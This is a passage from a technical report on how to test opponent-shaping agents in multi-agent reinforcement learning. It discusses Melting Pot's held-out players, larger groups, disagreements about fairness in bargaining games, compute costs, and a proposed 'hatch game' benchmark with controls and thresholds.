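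IPD in the Matrix, the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, fails the memory criterion, since the memoryless Good Shepherd achieved nearly two thirds of SHAPER's gain there. An environment can make memory more valuable by hiding something that only past behaviour reveals. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) does this in a Coin Game on a 5×5 board, where a red player may have a hidden altruistic role, in which case it gains nothing by taking a blue coin. The other players have to infer the role from the coins red collects. But the role is fixed, so an agent can infer it without influencing its partner.

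Tests with unfamiliar learners have so far changed very little about the learner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, renaming the two actions changed the language model's starting policy. Its probability of opening with heads in Matching Pennies ranged from 0.30 to 0.71, but every co-player still learned by PPO. Lee and colleagues went a little further by including in their tournaments a naive learner that learns faster than any that DUOS trained against. DUOS still got it to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so DUOS can evidently handle an unfamiliar learning speed. But the learner still updated with the same kind of gradient step. A stricter test would use a learner that explores differently or remembers more than one step.

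### Melting Pot's held-out players

Melting Pot, the suite that the grid-world matrix games come from, already has a strict protocol for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. It calls the physical game a substrate and the agents under test the focal population. Researchers can train agents on the substrate however they like, but never with the players reserved for the test, called the background population. A substrate and a background population form a scenario, and the main score is the focal players' average reward in it.

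Scenarios come in several modes. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, so a focal agent often has to adapt to their behavior. In resident mode, they are the minority, and the scenario usually tests whether the focal group keeps cooperating when they are present. In universalization mode, every player is a copy of one focal agent.

The designers train most background players by reinforcement learning, with rewards for specific events, and can combine the resulting behaviours with simple code. For example, one player in the river-cleaning game Clean Up cleans only if others are cleaning. The designers then run each candidate player for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

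Testing agents with held-out players reveals failures that self-play misses. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* compared selfish agents with agents trained on the whole group's average reward. In the grid-world Stag Hunt, two kinds of group-reward agent did about as well in self-play as their selfish versions, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

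The protocol can't test shaping as it stands, because it rules out learning during the test. A version for shaping would need four changes:

- **Hold back learning rules.** The test should use learning rules and starting policies that the shaper never met, where Melting Pot uses finished players.
- **Keep each learner for a whole trial.** Its parameters must carry over from one episode to the next and reset only when a new trial begins.
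- **Score the change in the learner.** *Melting Pot 2.0* suggests the background players' average reward as a secondary measure, to detect harmful side effects. Reward alone doesn't show learning, so the tester also needs to examine frozen copies of the learner.
- **Use the existing background players as negative controls.** The conditional cleaner in Clean Up behaves differently with different partners but learns nothing. If a measure of shaping finds an effect on this player, the measure is faulty.

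*OpenSocialJax* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, is closer to what shaping requires. Its agents play the same game repeatedly and keep a summary of earlier plays, while the layout and some hidden rules stay fixed. (It uses "trial" for a single play and "episode" for the whole series, the reverse of this report's usage.) An agent can therefore adapt to its partners, but it also learns the hidden rules as it plays. To separate these two kinds of learning, a tester would need to let the agents learn the rules before they meet the shaper.

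### More than two players

Adding players can make a game easier. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) tested SHAPER and LOLA in matrix games with three to five players. In the four- and five-player versions of one game, a shared resource survives only if at least three players contribute to protecting it. If everyone chooses at random, this happens 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five.

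A tester therefore needs to check the incentives at every group size. *SocialJax* (2025) does this by plotting the average reward for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. The table shows this method applied to Souly and colleagues' Stag Hunt with five players, where a hunt needs three hunters to succeed.

| Others hunting the stag | Reward for joining | Reward for staying out |
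|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | -3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.8 |

Each player gets 3 if everyone cooperates and 0 if no one does. A player gains by joining only if exactly two others are hunting. If fewer are hunting, the player puts effort into the hunt and gets nothing back, and if more are, the player does better by taking a share without helping. Unlike in the two-player Stag Hunt, a player has a reason to defect when everyone else cooperates.

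These incentives may explain why shaping became harder in larger groups. A lone shaper can add one hunter, but a learner has no immediate reason to join until another learner does too. SHAPER exploited its co-players in all the three-player games, but it struggled in larger groups when a majority had to cooperate. As the number of players grew, neither SHAPER nor LOLA achieved higher total rewards than naive learning.

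Adding shapers helped only in some games. In Snowdrift, where one player can clear the road for everyone, more shapers raised total reward because they coordinated on which naive learner to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. The results come from five runs per setting.

In these matrix games, a player makes one choice that affects all the others equally, so a shaper can't reward one learner while punishing another. A better environment would let players direct help at individuals. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) presents a game called Collect that allows this. Four players each have their own room, where coins of different colours appear. A player who collects a coin of another player's colour loses 1 point, and the other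 player gains 2.

A tester can place the coins so that each player can help only the next one in a ring. Everyone gains if everyone helps, but no player can directly repay the one that helped it, so ordinary tit-for-tat fails. A shaper in this ring would have to influence the player that helps it through the other players, and the tester could follow that influence from one player to the next.

### When players disagree about what is fair

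In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, the players' interests are symmetric and there is one obvious way to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games where players can cooperate in several ways and disagree about which is best. Its simplest example is based on Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

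| Version | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | Different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the symmetric version, the players can toss a coin that both can see and average 2.5 each. The coin toss satisfies every standard that treats the players alike. In the asymmetric version, Bach gives the highest total, 5 compared with 4 for Stravinsky, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. A coin toss gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two rewards. Each of the three choices follows from a reasonable principle, and two players who follow different principles can both end up with nothing.

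Stastny and colleagues built the same conflict into an asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. Two coins appear at a time, each red or blue. One is a Cooperation coin, which the players can collect only by stepping onto it together. The other is a Disagreement coin, which only the player of its colour can collect. The players earn the highest total by always taking the Cooperation coin, but this benefits one player more than the other. Under a standard that also values equality, the disadvantaged player may sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

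The main experiment modifies the tit-for-tat agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced with the original Coin Game. The modified agent's cooperative policy follows a chosen standard, and its punishment policy minimises the other player's reward. Some agents maximise total reward, while others subtract a penalty when the two players' recent rewards differ. A third group starts with one of these standards and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following the other.

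Agents trained separately, then played each other. A score of 1 means the outcome is the best possible by at least one of the two standards, and a score of 0 means perfect punishment, where neither player earns anything.

| First player's standard | Second player: total reward | Second player: equality | Second player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
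| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same standard of fairness cooperate well. When the first player maximises total reward and the second values equality, cooperation almost completely collapses, although both standards are reasonable. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing behaviour that followed a different standard because they mistook it for defection.

The failure depends on which player holds which standard. With the standards reversed, the score is 0.92, probably because the advantaged player now tolerates the other taking a Disagreement coin, while the disadvantaged player doesn't insist on taking any. Averaging the two arrangements would give 0.52 and hide the difference, so a test with unequal roles should report each arrangement separately.

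LOLA showed a similar weakness in the asymmetric concert game. Its agents reached an efficient outcome with the partner they had trained with, but different training runs settled on different composers, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma, all pairs from different runs cooperated. Stastny and colleagues expect unmodified LOLA to fail in the symmetric concert game too.

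These scores probably overstate how well separately developed agents would cooperate. The agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers chose the training settings that worked best in self-play. They also discarded LOLA runs of the bargaining Coin Game in which neither agent learned to collect coins. The agents were not learning during the evaluation, so the results concern cooperation between fixed policies.

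The experiment still matters for shaping, because a shaper could resolve such a conflict by teaching its co-player one standard. Both rewards would rise, but the shaper would have an incentive to teach the standard that favours itself. Agents that accept either standard are especially open to this: when one is paired with an agent that insists on equality, both end up following the equality standard. A tester should therefore report which standard the co-player learns and run the shaper in both roles.

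### Cost and the case for small games

Each requirement increases the compute a test needs and makes its result harder to explain. Melting Pot's benchmark agents trained for a billion steps each. SHAPER's grid-world training used about a million trials, each with a fresh learner. If each learner needed a billion steps, training one shaper would take $10^{15}$ steps, or about 290 days even at the 40 million steps a second that Rutherford and colleagues measured for the Coin Game.

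There is a good case that researchers can learn more from small diagnostic games than from large ones. The clearest evidence of influence in this field, Lee and colleagues' freezing test, comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Khan and colleagues introduced a new grid-world test for shapers but ran their memory tests in matrix games. Failure is also more informative in a small game. No agent in the first Melting Pot benchmark learned its cooking games, so a shaper's failure in such a game would be little evidence about its ability to shape.

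Large benchmarks can also combine too many abilities in one score. *Beyond the high score* (2025) estimates separate cooperative abilities from Melting Pot contest scores and the demands of each scenario. This makes the scores more informative, but someone still has to decide which abilities each scenario demands.

The argument for small games is convincing for questions about how a method works, but not for claims about long sequences of actions or groups of learners, which a two-action game can't represent. The best compromise is probably an environment that adds these difficulties one at a time and stays small enough to run all the controls.

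### A worked design: the hatch game

The hatch game is an invented example of such an environment. It starts with two players, A and B, in separate 4×4 rooms. Four tokens appear at random positions at the start of each round. A player can carry one token at a time, either to a bin in one corner or to a hatch in the opposite corner. Putting a token in the bin earns the player 1 point, while putting it through the hatch is a gift that earns the other player 2 points.

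A round lasts 50 steps, enough to deliver all four tokens from any starting layout. Neither player can see the other's room. On the last step, each player sees how many gifts it received, and the game gives out all rewards. The count then disappears, and the players and tokens move to new random positions.

In the unequal version, a gift to A is worth 3 points instead of 2. The table gives the rewards per round, with A's first.

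| Gifts from A, gifts from B | Equal version | Unequal version |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 12, 8 |
| 4, 3 | 6, 9 | 9, 9 |
| 4, 0 | 0, 12 | 0, 12 |
| 0, 4 | 12, 0 | 16, 0 |

Both versions are social dilemmas, because keeping a token always earns its owner more in the current round. The unequal version also has two reasonable ways to cooperate. Both players can give everything, which earns the highest total, or B can keep one token, which makes their rewards equal.

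The rules meet several of the requirements. Cooperating takes many steps, and the room holds no evidence of what the partner did in the previous round, so a player has to remember the gift count throughout the next round to reciprocate. A shaper can't take the learner's tokens or block its way, so the learner can always practise. Because the players are in separate rooms, they can't watch or obstruct each other. This makes the game less realistic, but it removes the main alternative explanations for a high score in the Coin Game.

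**Horizons.** After each round, the episode continues with probability 0.9, so it lasts ten rounds on average and learners can't predict when it will end. The learners' discount factor has to be much higher than usual. At 0.96 per step, a reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.13 of its value, so a returned gift wouldn't make up for what the learner gave away. At 0.999, it counts for 0.95, which makes reciprocity worthwhile. Trials last 240 episodes, and the tester scores only the first 200 to exclude a final betrayal. The tester should extend the trials if learners need more than about 60 episodes to adapt to a tit-for-tat partner.

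Before a trial, each co-player practises alone, with a light showing whether the bin or the hatch currently gives a reward. It learns to use both without coming to prefer either. During training, the shaper's co-players are PPO learners, each with one of three learning rates, and their starting policies vary. The test adds faster and slower PPO learners, a REINFORCE learner, and a learner that estimates the value of each action.

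The tester freezes copies of each learner after 0, 50, 100 and 200 episodes. Each copy plays with a scripted partner that always gives two tokens, and the tester records the share of tokens that the copy gives away. The tester also runs games with a partner that gives everything and one that gives nothing, to see whether the learner reciprocates.

As controls, other learners with the same starting policies train with a naive learner, a tit-for-tat player or a replay partner. The replay partner repeats the number of tokens the shaper gave in each round of a different trial, so its gifts don't depend on what the current learner does. The tester also trains a memoryless shaper and uses the scripted tit-for-tat player as a co-player that can't learn.

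The next table lists the results that would support or count against each claim. Differences in the share of tokens given to the scripted partner are in percentage points.

| Claim | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| The shaper influences learning | At least 20 points from learners trained with a naive partner | The 95% interval lies within 5 points of zero |
| Its responses to the learner matter | At least 10 points from learners trained with the replay partner | The 95% interval lies within 5 points of zero |
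| It needs memory | The memoryless shaper has at most a quarter of the effect | The memoryless shaper has at least three quarters of the effect |
| It can influence unfamiliar learners | At least half the effect on familiar learners | Less than a quarter of that effect |
| It can handle unequal interests | At least 20 points in both roles | An effect in only one role |

Results between these limits are inconclusive. If the standard deviation across learners were 15 points, 100 learners per condition would give a 95% interval of about 4 points either side of the estimate, which is just precise enough to distinguish no effect from a small one. The tester should repeat the comparison with at least five separately trained shapers.

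A negative result is evidence against the shaper only if the tit-for-tat partner changes the learners. If it doesn't, the learners may be unable to discover reciprocity in this game, and the tester should fix the environment first. The shaper also passes if it makes learners less generous, so the tester should report both players' rewards.

Training would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. A trial has about 120,000 steps, so a million trials would need about 120 billion steps, nearly twice as many as SHAPER's grid-world training. If the game ran as fast as the grid world, training one shaper would take about nine days on a machine with eight graphics processors, and training all five one after another would take about six weeks.

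A third room, with a third player, should be added only after the two-player tests succeed. Each player would have a hatch to each of the others, so a shaper could reward one learner and withhold gifts from the other. The tester would record each learner's gifts to the shaper and to the other learner separately, because a shaper might teach both learners to give to it and nothing to each other. Closing three of the six hatches would turn the game into a ring like the one in Collect. If a shaper succeeded with two players and failed in the ring, movement and memory would be unlikely to explain the failure, since both games require them equally.
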